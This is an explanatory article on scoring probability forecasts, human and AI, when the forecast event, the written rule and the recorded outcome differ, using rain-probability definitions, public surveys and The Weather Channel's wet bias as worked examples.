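# Scoring AI predictions when the predicted event is ambiguously defined

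## How a forecast is scored, and the three events that must match

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that an event will happen. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and AI researchers now use them to test how well language models predict elections, economic figures and product launches. To score a forecast, someone compares the stated probability with a record of what happened, which weather services call verification. The comparison is fair only if the probability and the record refer to the same event, and in practice the two events often differ slightly.

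A forecaster who gives a "40% chance of rain in the city tomorrow" may mean a 40% chance that at least one shower will reach some part of the city at any time that day. The written scoring rule may count the day as rainy only if at least 0.2 mm falls at the airport between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The airport gauge may lose a little light rain to evaporation and register nothing on a day when 0.2 mm fell.

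The claimed event is what the forecaster meant when giving the probability. The criterion event is what the written rule requires for a "yes", and the recorded event is what the gauge, report, dataset or grader registers as yes or no. An event mismatch is any difference between two of these events.

Tests of AI forecasters have the same parts. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ask AI agents whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, and take the answer from the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. This criterion is precise, but statistical offices revise their first estimates, so an agent that worked out how much the British economy actually grew would have answered a slightly different question.

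Mismatch is different from ambiguity and observation error. A sentence is ambiguous if it has several readings. "Rain in the city" could mean rain anywhere in the city or rain at a given spot, a difference that confuses forecasters as well as the public. Ambiguity doesn't harm a score if everyone happens to pick the same reading. A mismatch can arise without ambiguity when the forecast and the rule are both clear, but the forecast is about the whole city and the rule is about the airport. An observation error occurs when everyone has the same reading but the instrument records the wrong result. This also makes the recorded event differ from the criterion event, so the algebra below covers it too. A better gauge can fix an observation error, but not a rule that names the wrong place.

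### Calibration and the Brier score

One day's weather cannot show whether a 40% chance of rain was the right forecast, since 40% is compatible with both rain and a dry day. Scorers therefore pool many forecasts and look at calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. Weather forecasters call this reliability. Brown (2002) writes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that the event should occur on 20% of the occasions when the forecast was 0.20. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, with stated probability on the horizontal axis, observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of similar forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the stated probabilities were too high.

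AI researchers often summarize the diagram with one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the "yes" rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

Calibration alone is a low bar. In a city where it rains on a quarter of all days, a forecaster who says 25% every morning has perfect calibration and tells nobody anything. The Brier score takes in more. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

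Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. If we group the forecasts by stated probability, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, so it measures how far the points lie from the diagonal. Refinement is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones well, and it lowers the score. (Weather forecasters call this term resolution, but in forecasting contests that word means the decision that a question came out yes or no.) Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, and the forecaster has no influence on it. It is larger for an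 event that happens half the time than for a rare one, which is easier to predict.

Suppose a forecaster issues 1,000 forecasts of 10% and 1,000 of 40%, and it rains on 100 of the 10% days and 400 of the 40% days. Calibration error is zero. It rained on 25% of all days, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Every forecast is 0.15 away from that overall frequency, so refinement is 0.15² = 0.0225. The Brier score is 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165.

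A good Brier score does not prove good calibration, because a strong result on one term of the score can offset a weak result on another. A forecaster who distinguishes well between events that happen and events that don't can score well while being overconfident. Wang and colleagues therefore report calibration error alongside the Brier score, since anyone who weighs a probability against possible losses needs the probability itself to be accurate.

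### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is also popular because it is a proper scoring rule, a property that matters more for what follows. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines this property for an outcome Y that is 1 with probability p and a score S where lower is better. The rule is proper if reporting p gives an expected score at least as low as reporting any other number, and strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% expects the best score by reporting 40%.

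Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes 40% and reports 40% expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Reporting 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.40, so the rule rewards forecasters for claiming certainty they do not have. Small changes can also make a good rule fail. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes strictly proper rules as a kind of "truth serum" and then shows that putting extra weight on one of the two outcomes is enough to make them fail. If a scorer doubles the Brier penalty on rainy days, the forecaster who believes 40% should report 57%.

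The guarantee of honesty concerns Y, the outcome entered into the formula. In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) state that a proper rule never favours another forecast over the true distribution of the verification data. Those data can contain errors because instruments fail, radar estimates are used in place of gauge readings, and gridded weather datasets carry the errors of the models that produced them. A strictly proper score therefore encourages an honest forecast of the recorded event. Whether that is also an honest forecast of the claimed event depends on whether the two events match.

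### What a mismatch costs

The cost is easy to work out. Let p be the true probability of the claimed event, and let q be the probability that the record comes out "yes". A forecaster who knows p and reports it gets a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q, and of p² with probability 1 − q. The expected Brier score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the average score that the best possible forecast of the record would get. The term (p − q)² is the extra penalty for forecasting p instead of q. It is zero when p equals q, which can happen even if the events are different. For example, two gauges on opposite sides of town may each catch rain on 40% of such days, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the average score.

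To get q from p, we need two error rates. Let a be the chance that the record shows "yes" when the claimed event did not happen, and b the chance that it shows "no" when the event did happen. Adding up the two ways of getting a "yes",

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the same relation for human annotators who sometimes give the wrong label. The relation relies on the restrictive assumption that the error rates do not depend on the forecast.

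In a numerical example, the true chance of rain somewhere in the city is p = 0.40. The airport gauge misses one city rain day in five, mostly because the shower fell elsewhere, so b = 0.20. Because of some fault, it registers rain on one dry day in fifty, so a = 0.02. Then q = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.332. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.2218 + 0.0046 = 0.2264, where the mismatch adds the 0.0046.

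That looks tiny, and the total is even better than the 0.24 the same forecast would expect against a record of the claimed event. The airport sees rain less often than the city does, and a rarer event is easier to predict. The forecaster with 2,000 forecasts shows how all the terms move at once:

| Scored against | Rain on the 10% days | Rain on the 40% days | Calibration | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score |
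|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed event | 100 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 |
| Gauge record | 98 of 1,000 | 332 of 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0137 | 0.1688 | 0.1574 |

When scored against the gauge, this perfectly calibrated forecaster shows a calibration error and appears to lose almost 40% of its skill at telling wet days from dry ones, yet its total score improves. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on checking forecasters by their own numbers, suggests computing the score a forecaster should expect if every stated probability were right, and treating a large gap between that and the actual score as a sign of a problem. Here the expected score is 0.165 and the actual score is 0.157, which most people would take as mildly good news.

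With these error rates, q = 0.02 + 0.78p, so the points on the reliability diagram fall on a line flatter than the diagonal. Days with a true 80% chance of rain are recorded as rainy 64% of the time, and days with a true 95% chance 76% of the time. Days with a true 5% chance are recorded as rainy nearly 6% of the time. A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on the claimed event therefore looks overconfident, because their high probabilities appear too high and their low ones too low.

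The same arithmetic can hide a real fault. Suppose a forecaster understates the chance of rain in the city, saying 64% when the true chance is 80% and 33% when it is 40%. Anyone planning an outdoor wedding is getting bad advice. Yet the gauge will register rain on 64% and 33% of those days, so the points will sit on the diagonal and the forecaster will seem unbiased.

Brown gives figures for a set of short-term forecasts of icing on aircraft in flight. The forecasts gave icing an average probability of 46%, while observers reported it on only 35% of occasions. The usual interpretation is that the forecasters overstated the probability of icing by an average of 11 percentage points. But if the observers had missed 24% of the true icing and made no false reports, the forecasts would have been right on average. The two averages are consistent with either explanation.

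### Why the reliability diagram cannot settle it

A point at 40% stated and 33% recorded is consistent with a forecaster who overstates the chance of rain and a perfect gauge. It is equally consistent with a perfect forecaster and a gauge that misses a fifth of the rain, or with many combinations of the two errors. Each point gives only the recorded frequency, which depends on three unknowns: the true frequency of the claimed event and the error rates a and b. The flattened line is at most a hint of gauge error, because an overconfident forecaster can produce the same line even when the gauge is perfect.

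Ten years of forecasts would give a more precise estimate of the 33% but would not determine the unknowns. Hanada and Futami point out that, in annotated data generally, a larger sample usually does not remove the bias, and one annotator's answers are not enough to work out that annotator's error rates. Three annotators are enough under certain conditions, and so are two if the cases also split into groups in which the event is more and less common. The main condition is that, among cases with the same true answer, the annotators' mistakes are independent of each other.

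That condition is hard to meet for rain. Two gauges at the same airport would both miss a shower on the far side of town, and their agreement would make the record look better than it is. A scorer who wants to separate mismatch from miscalibration needs information that isn't in the diagram, such as readings from a denser network of gauges. Asking the forecaster what the forecast meant would also help, and would cost less.

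This matters because people act on the diagram. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions a common suggestion for dealing with a poorly calibrated forecaster, which is to read their 30% as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days when they say 30%. That is sensible when the record is sound. But if forecasts for the city were scored against rain at the airport, the adjustment turns a forecast of rain in the city into a forecast of rain at the airport, and a user who wanted to know about the city is worse off than before.

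Hanada and Futami measured how calibrating to noisy labels harms predictions. They took predictors trained on four public datasets, adjusted them to fit labels from simulated annotators who made mistakes at fixed rates, and then checked calibration against the original labels. On an income dataset, fitting the predictions bin by bin to the average noisy label raised the calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. When they first corrected the labels for the estimated error rates, the error fell to 0.8 points. The simulated annotators behaved just as the correction assumes, which favored the correction, but the harm from the uncorrected adjustment does not depend on that. *LWCal* (2026), which presents a method for the same problem, concludes that the labels used for calibration can themselves be more or less reliable. This also applies to tests of AI forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting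 Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) checked 100 automatically resolved questions by hand and found four wrong outcomes.

### Honest forecasts and good scores

A proper score rewards the forecaster who best predicts the record, even when the record differs from the claimed event. In the earlier example, the chance of rain was 40% in the city and 33.2% in the gauge. When the gauge decides the outcome, a forecaster who honestly reports 40% for the city has an expected Brier score of 0.2264. One who has studied the gauge and reports 33.2% has an expected score of 0.2218, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. If we could score both against rain in the city, the honest forecast would have the better expected score, at 0.2400 compared with 0.2446.

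Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, states that when observations contain errors, proper rules can favour forecasters who issue worse forecasts of the truth. Scores also change with the quality of the observations, which can mask real changes in performance. In the running example, suppose the city installs enough gauges to catch every shower, so that b drops from 0.20 to zero while a stays at 0.02. The expected score for the same 40% forecasts then worsens from 0.2264 to 0.2424, even though the observations have improved.

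This puts forecasters in conflict with a long-standing standard in forecasting. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, quality is how well forecasts match the corresponding observations, and value is how much forecasts benefit people who use them to make decisions. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a reference page from an Australian weather research centre, describes consistency as agreement with the forecaster's "best judgement about the situation", given what the forecaster knows. Murphy also showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value.

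A strictly proper score is supposed to reward consistency, but it stops doing so when the event scored differs from the event named in the forecast. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain in the city is 40% but announces 33% gives up consistency for a better score, and the public gets a number that nobody believes about the event it names. Scores also measure quality only if the observations match the forecasts, as the definition of quality requires. The forecaster can honestly keep the 33% by changing the words. A forecast of "33% chance that the airport gauge registers rain" is consistent and also scores best, but it is of little use to someone on the other side of town.

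The other solution is to correct the score. Ferro constructed error-corrected rules, which on average give the score a forecast would have received against the truth. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for the Brier score, which adds a correction to the ordinary penalty for the recorded outcome. The correction is the ordinary penalty minus the penalty for the opposite outcome, multiplied by the chance of a recording error (b if the record shows "yes", a if it shows "no") and divided by 1 − a − b. For the 40% forecast, the corrected score is 0.411 when the gauge registers rain and 0.155 when it does not. Since the gauge registers rain 33.2% of the time, the average is 0.24, the same as the forecast's average score against the truth.

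The correction needs good values for a and b, which the reliability diagram cannot supply. It also becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1, when the record is almost unrelated to the claimed event. Wessel and colleagues point out that it assumes recording errors are unrelated to the forecast among cases with the same true outcome. This assumption usually fails when the event is a threshold on a continuous quantity. On a day of faint drizzle, for example, the forecaster is unsure and the gauge is also most likely to err. They therefore used an extension in which the error rates vary with the forecast probability. It still estimates the true score without bias, but it is no longer proper, so it is better suited to comparing existing forecasts than to rewarding forecasters for future ones.

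## Chance of rain: a point, an area or a stretch of time

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began to include a percentage chance of rain in its public forecasts across the country. *Precipitation Probability*, the agency's explanatory page for the public, defines this number as the chance that at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of rain or melted snow will fall at any given point in the forecast area within a stated period. A 40% chance of rain in a county this afternoon means that a person standing anywhere in the county has a 40% chance of rain between noon and 6 p.m.

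The official event is rain at "any given point", meaning one particular point rather than at least one point somewhere in the area. The forecaster in the earlier example was forecasting a different event, because the 40% was the chance that a shower would reach some part of the city.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to public weather forecasts* has nearly the same definition, with a slightly lower threshold and "any random point of the forecast region" as the place. Private companies have differed more, especially in the period their forecasts cover. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel, an American forecaster, told Bickel and Kim that the company estimated a chance of rain for each hour between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and published the highest (*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, 2008). Bickel, Floehr and Kim wrote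 to each provider for *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011) and found that CustomWeather gave the chance for the whole 24-hour day.

| Provider | Amount that counts | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) | Any given point in the forecast area | The stated period; 12 hours for a daytime forecast |
| Government of Canada | 0.2 mm of rain or 0.2 cm of snow | Any random point of the region | The forecast period |
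| The Weather Channel, 2004–2010 | 0.01 inch in Bickel and Kim's scoring | A zip code or city | 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time |
| CustomWeather, 2008–2010 | Any measurable amount in Bickel and colleagues' scoring | The surroundings of a weather station | The whole local day |

The rain thresholds hardly differ, although a fall of exactly 0.2 mm counts as rain in Canada but not in the United States. The time windows matter more. Bickel and colleagues compared almost 13 million forecasts with readings from 734 American weather stations and found rain in about 22% of 12-hour windows but 31% of 24-hour days. Perfect forecasts for the whole day would therefore appear to overstate rain by about nine percentage points if someone scored them against daytime rain only. Two 12-hour windows can also cover different hours. The National Weather Service's ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on the East Coast but from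 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the West Coast, so a 5 p.m. shower in Los Angeles counted for The Weather Channel's daytime forecast but not for the government's.

Some forecasts give no percentage. Canada's forecasts include one only when it lies between 30 and 70. The National Weather Service left out 0% and usually 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. They thought most readers would do the same, which is reasonable, but a forecaster who believed the chance was 10% then got the score for a forecast of 0%. This may be one reason the National Weather Service's forecasts looked too dry in their results.

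### Confidence times coverage

The National Weather Service explains that forecasters calculate the chance of rain by multiplying their confidence that rain will form in or move into the area by the share of the area they expect it to cover. If a forecaster is 80% certain of rain but expects it to reach only half the area, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The forecast is also 40% if a band of rain would cover the whole area but has only a 40% chance of arriving.

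The coverage in this formula has to be the coverage *if it rains at all*. The weather site AlabamaWX quotes a version of the Weather Service's explanation that includes this condition, and without it the formula gives too low a number. In the first case above, there is an 80% chance that half the area gets wet and a 20% chance that it all stays dry, so the average coverage over all such days is 40%. A forecaster who multiplied that average by the 80% confidence would count the chance of no rain twice and forecast 32% instead of 40%.

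The product also doesn't show which of its two factors is small. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, publishes a table that matches percentages to both words of uncertainty, such as "slight chance", and words of coverage, such as "isolated". For someone planning a countywide event, the two kinds of wording describe very different days, even at the same percentage.

### The average point and the whole area

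People often take a 30% chance of rain to mean that 30% of the area will get wet. That is right on average but wrong about any particular day, when the rain may cover all of the area or none of it. Winkler and Murphy (1975) give the short proof in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*.

Suppose the area contains K rain gauges. Let pᵢ be the chance of rain at gauge i, and let θᵢ be 1 if it rains there and 0 if it does not. The share of gauges that get wet is the sum of the θᵢ divided by K. The expected value of each θᵢ is pᵢ, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

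expected coverage = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pK) / K = average point probability

The equality holds even if the gauges are not independent of each other, as when one storm wets them all or a shower at one makes a shower at the next less likely.

The chance of rain *somewhere* in the area is at least as large as the chance at the point most likely to get rain, because rain at that point counts as rain in the area. It can be far larger. In an example from the television station WDRB, a forecaster is certain that showers will develop and expects them to cover 30% of the area. If nobody can tell where they will fall, each point has a 30% chance of rain, but the area has a 100% chance. If instead a large weather system has a 30% chance of arriving and would wet the whole area, the chance is 30% both at each point and for the area.

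On the showery day, a forecaster who meant rain somewhere in the area could forecast 100% and be right every time. If those forecasts were scored at a single gauge, their expected Brier score would be 0.70 by the mismatch formula given earlier, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30%.

How far apart the two chances are depends on how large the patches of rain are. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, recounts a model that the meteorologist Edward Epstein published in 1966. The forecast area is a circle, which we can give an area of 1, and circular patches of rain, each of area Q, fall at random over a much larger region. A patch wets a given point if its centre lies within one patch radius of the point. It wets some part of the forecast area if its centre lies within one patch radius of the area's edge, which is a larger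 target. Comparing the two targets gives

1 − area chance = (1 − point chance)^k, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)²

If each patch is a hundred times as large as the forecast area, k is 1.21, and a 30% chance at a point becomes a 35% chance for the area. If the patches are the same size as the area, k is 4 and the area chance is 76%. If they are a tenth of its size, the area is almost certain to get some rain. Winter rain from large weather systems resembles the first case and summer thunderstorms resemble the last, so confusing the chance at a point with the chance for an area causes the largest errors in summer.

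Meteorologists argued early on about which of these quantities to publish. Wilks describes a 1968 proposal by a writer named Curtiss to redefine the number as the expected coverage. Epstein replied that a point chance suits users better and that explaining expected coverage to the public would add needless complication. If the chance is the same everywhere in the area, he argued, the coverage figure adds no information, as the proof above confirms. The official definition stayed with the point. (Outlooks for severe storms "within 25 miles" of a point use a third kind of place, between a point and a whole forecast area.)

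### Twelve hours at 30%

Many weather apps now show a chance of rain for each hour. If every hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. shows 30%, those numbers are not enough to calculate the chance of staying dry all day.

Suppose each of twelve hours in a day has a 30% chance of rain. If it will either rain for all twelve hours or not at all, the chance of rain during the day is also 30%. If the hours are independent, the chance that all twelve are dry is 0.7¹², or 1.4%, so the chance of some rain is about 99%. The chance of some rain can also be 100%, for example when a band of showers is sure to pass and wet three or four of the hours, but nobody knows which ones. In all three cases the expected number of wet hours is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6, for the same reason that the average chance of rain at points across an area equals the expected share of the area that gets rain.

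Real weather falls between the extremes. *Probability of precipitation*, an encyclopedia article copied on doc.surf, gives the example of a hurricane with a one-in-five chance of reaching a stretch of coast. If it arrives, it will rain for several hours, so the hours are strongly dependent and the chance of rain in one hour is close to the chance for the whole period. Local thunderstorms come and go, so the hourly chance may be lower than the daily one.

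The station data of Bickel and colleagues allow a rough check on how much rain persists between day and night. Rain fell in 22% of daytime windows. Assuming nights were as wet as days, rain would have fallen on 39% of whole days if day and night were independent, and on 22% if they always agreed. The observed figure was 31%, about halfway between the two.

The Weather Channel published the highest hourly chance of rain as its chance for the whole 12-hour window. If the hourly chances were right, that number was too low or, at best, exactly right. This matters for the dispute about its forecasts, discussed below.

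### What forecasters have meant by it

Forecasters may not understand "chance of rain" the way the official definition does. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a questionnaire sent to National Weather Service forecasters in May and June 1972. Murphy and Winkler mailed 1,015 copies and got 689 back (68%). Half the copies listed the possible answers in reverse order, to check whether the order influenced the replies.

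The forecasters disagreed about how to define the event. Winkler and Murphy report that 40.1% preferred the official definition, 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, 14.5% preferred the expected coverage, and the rest gave other answers. Forecasters could prefer another definition and still follow the official one, but the replies also showed that they sometimes used other definitions in their actual forecasts.

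Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, mention that forecasters apparently changed definitions depending on the type of precipitation, the local terrain, and whether they expected a measurable amount or only a trace. A trace is too little rain to measure, so a forecaster who counted it used a lower threshold than the smallest amount a gauge could measure. About half of the forecasters also said they were affected by their impressions of how the public read the numbers. Some moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, and others toward the usual frequency of rain at that time of year. These adjustments, though not differences of definition, also made the published number differ from the forecaster's belief.

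The same two researchers then tested whether forecasters could distinguish the definitions when they had them in writing. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters at the Weather Service office in St. Louis made a set of forecasts each time they were on public forecasting duty. Each set included the average point chance of rain for the metropolitan area, the chance at each of five gauges, the chance at one or more of 20 gauges, and the expected share of the 20 that would get wet. The response sheets repeated the definitions. The experiment produced 771 sets of forecasts.

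The forecasters did very well at predicting rain at a point. Rain fell at the average gauge in 22.7% of the periods, and their average point forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of that. In 93% of the sets, they gave the same number for the average point chance and the expected coverage, which must be mathematically equal. They did badly for the area, giving an average chance of 24.0% that at least one gauge would record rain, when this happened in 33.2% of the periods.

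In 89% of the individual sets, the area chance equalled the highest of the five point chances, which is correct only if any rain in the area is sure to hit that point. In another 8%, the area chance was lower than the highest point chance, which is impossible. The forecasters had apparently worked out one number and used it for every question.

The observations illustrate the product of confidence and coverage. At least one gauge recorded rain in 33.2% of the periods, and in those periods an average of 68% of the gauges were wet. Multiplying the two gives the 22.7%. Confusing a point with an area caused a relatively small error here because the data covered winter rain in flat country, where all 20 gauges agreed in 78% of the periods. Summer thunderstorms would probably have made the error much larger.

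The experiment complicates the questionnaire answers. A forecaster who says the probability refers to the whole area may still give one that fits a point, because experience and feedback from the official gauge have trained the forecaster on points. Such forecasts would show a dry bias if scored over the whole area, but almost none if scored at the gauge.

The area reading persisted after the 1970s. The news organization KSL published a forecaster's answer to a reader who had a bet with his brother about what a 30% chance of rain means. The forecaster said it means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inch falling in the forecast area, and that rain in one town verifies the forecast. The threshold is the official one, but the forecaster wrongly applied it to the area as a whole instead of to any given point in it. When scattered showers are certain to fall somewhere in the area, this reading would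 count a 30% forecast as a success every time.

### What the public understands

Critics of rain probabilities argued that the public did not understand them and that forecasters should go back to describing the chance of rain in words. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) suspected that earlier surveys had failed to separate two possible misunderstandings, about what 30% means and about which event the 30% refers to. In May 1979 they gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students who had answered a newspaper advertisement.

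One question listed four possible meanings of a 30% forecast: rain for 30% of the time, a 30% chance at any particular point, a 30% chance somewhere in the area, or rain over 30% of the area if it rained at all. Only 39% of respondents chose the point, which is the official meaning, while 56% chose "somewhere in the area". Respondents did much better on questions about the probability itself, with 90% correctly interpreting an 80% forecast and 65% a 20% forecast. Most of those who got the 20% forecast wrong chose "exactly 2 times" in 10, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly".

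The researchers also asked about a forecast without numbers, "precipitation is likely today", and 28% chose the point reading. The difference from 39% was not statistically significant, and it did not support the idea that numbers had caused the confusion. In pretests with 236 people in other cities, 51% chose the point and 43% an area. The small Eugene sample is therefore weak evidence of how common each reading was nationally, but both groups clearly disagreed about which event the forecast described.

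For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in the fall of 2002. They asked whether a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", the answer the researchers counted as correct. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities chose it, and the most popular answer there was "time".

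New Yorkers had seen rain probabilities in the media since 1965, but exposure explains only part of the pattern. Dutch forecasts had included them since 1975, and people in Amsterdam still preferred the "time" interpretation. Across individuals, the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts had a correlation of only 0.2 with choosing the correct answer.

Unlike Murphy and colleagues, Gigerenzer and colleagues think the main problem is the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage counts. A forecaster has many similar days in mind, while the listener may be thinking of the hours of one day. The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. In Eugene, two of the four answers carefully described a probability at a point and a probability in an area, and almost everyone chose one of them. In the five cities, nobody could choose between a point and an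 area, because the correct answer was only that it rains on 30% of such days. That answer doesn't specify where it rains, so a person could get the reference class right and still have the wrong event in mind.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend telling the public that three in ten such forecasts are followed by "at least a trace of rain". This wording also names no place, and "a trace" is below the official threshold. They quote a website for the Italian town of Sirmione, which says that 70% does not mean 70% of the time or of the region, but a 70% chance of rain somewhere in the region. The Dutch weather service matched chances of 10–30% to rain "almost nowhere" and 30–70% to rain "in some places", which encourages people to read the number as the share of the area that will get rain. Robert Mureau, a member of its staff, told the researchers that the confusion was striking even among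 meteorologists.

Later American work came mainly from the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues. They studied more than 450 undergraduates in the Pacific Northwest, according to USA Today (2009). The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that only about half knew what a 20% chance of rain meant, and that many took it as a share of the area or of the time. Joslyn's group also found that pie charts with a quarter of the circle full of raindrops encouraged people to read the forecast as rain over a quarter of the area or the day. Adding the chance of no rain to the forecast improved understanding, perhaps because "70% chance of no rain" makes no sense if it is certain to rain over part of the area.

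Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2012), in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, repeated several of these questions with 92 students in Manchester. Asked to explain a 60% chance of rain in their own words, 66% restated it and 4% gave something like the "days" answer. Few mentioned area or time, but Peachey and colleagues point out that a restatement does not show what the person thinks the 60% refers to. The results could mean British students are less confused than Americans, or that an open question reveals less confusion than multiple choice does. The same survey gave similar results with 126 students in Seattle, which favours the second explanation.

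Misreading the forecast may not change behaviour much. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The reading would matter more to someone judging whether the forecast was right, since a person who expects 30% of the area to get wet will consider a completely dry day a failed forecast.

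### The Weather Channel's wet bias

The best-known charge of dishonesty in rain forecasting is against The Weather Channel. *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that for years, when the company gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasters call this overstatement the wet bias. Silver gave a commercial reason for it, which is that people shrug off an unexpectedly sunny day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic.

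Bickel and Kim's verification shows the same pattern. Every day from November 2004 to January 2006, they copied the company's forecasts for one place in each of the 50 states from its website and compared them with hourly rain records from the nearest suitable station. They dropped eight places where the station was too far away or its elevation was too different, which left 169,163 forecasts, for the same day and up to nine days ahead. Stations were on average 7 km from the forecast location.

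Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones were not. The company gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time. The 20% forecasts made up 28% of the total and were 14.5 points too high, so they account for about four-fifths of the overall bias.

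The difference in time period between the forecast and the record is the easiest to check, and it cannot explain the wet bias without exaggeration. The published number was the highest hourly chance, while the record covered all the hours in the window. As shown above, that mismatch should make honest forecasts look too dry. If the hourly chances followed the official threshold, they were even more exaggerated than the published comparison suggests.

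Bickel and Kim collected same-day forecasts around midday Eastern time and excluded any rain that had fallen before the forecast. This left about eight hours of the twelve-hour window in the eastern states, and most or all of it farther west. If the published number still referred to the full window, a calibrated 20% forecast would imply about a 13 or 14% chance of rain in the remaining eight hours, which is well above 5.5%. The next-day forecasts, which had full windows everywhere, were also miscalibrated at 20% and below.

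A lower threshold for rain may explain some of the gap. If the company's forecasters counted traces of rain, the gauge would miss some of the events they had in mind, and light rain is probably more common on days with low forecasts. But raising 5.5% to 20% would require more than two and a half days with only a trace for every day with measurable rain, which seems too many.

Confusion between a point and an area is harder to dismiss as an explanation. By Epstein's formula, a 5.5% chance at a point corresponds to a 20% chance somewhere in the area if the showers are about as large as the area, which is plausible for summer showers over a town. This explanation also fits the seasonal pattern, since the same-day bias was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the colder months. But with showers of that size, a forecast of 40% for the area should be followed by rain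 at the gauge only 12% of the time, and the company's 40% forecasts were well calibrated at the gauge. Its forecasters would have had to mean the area when they gave low numbers and the point when they gave higher ones. That is conceivable given what Murphy and Winkler learned about forecasters' habits, but Bickel and Kim found a simpler cause.

The company's human forecasters edited the percentages only indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program appears to have treated all percentages below 30 as nearly equivalent. It would not lower a chance from 20% to 5% if 20% already fitted the description. This would explain why the bias was concentrated below 30%,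 though Bickel and Kim say only that the bias "could be" a by-product of the tool.

Silver presents the bias as deliberate and writes, in a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, that the company was willing to admit to it. He quotes Rose, whom he describes as a former vice president, as saying that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Rose had also explained the forecasting procedure to Bickel and Kim. His statement is the closest thing to a reply from the company. It confirms that the bias suited the business, but doesn't establish how much of it anyone had added on purpose.

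The pattern of the bias is also evidence against the simplest commercial explanation. Suppose forecasters cared 4.3 times as much about unexpected rain as about an unexpectedly dry day. Under a Brier penalty weighted this way, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 5.5% would do best to announce 20%, as Silver's account requires. But one who believed it was 40% would announce 74%, and the company's higher forecasts aren't inflated like that. To fit the data, deliberate exaggeration would have to stop at around 30%, as the effect of the editing tool does. Both explanations could still be true, since a company that benefits from a fault in its software has little reason to fix it quickly.

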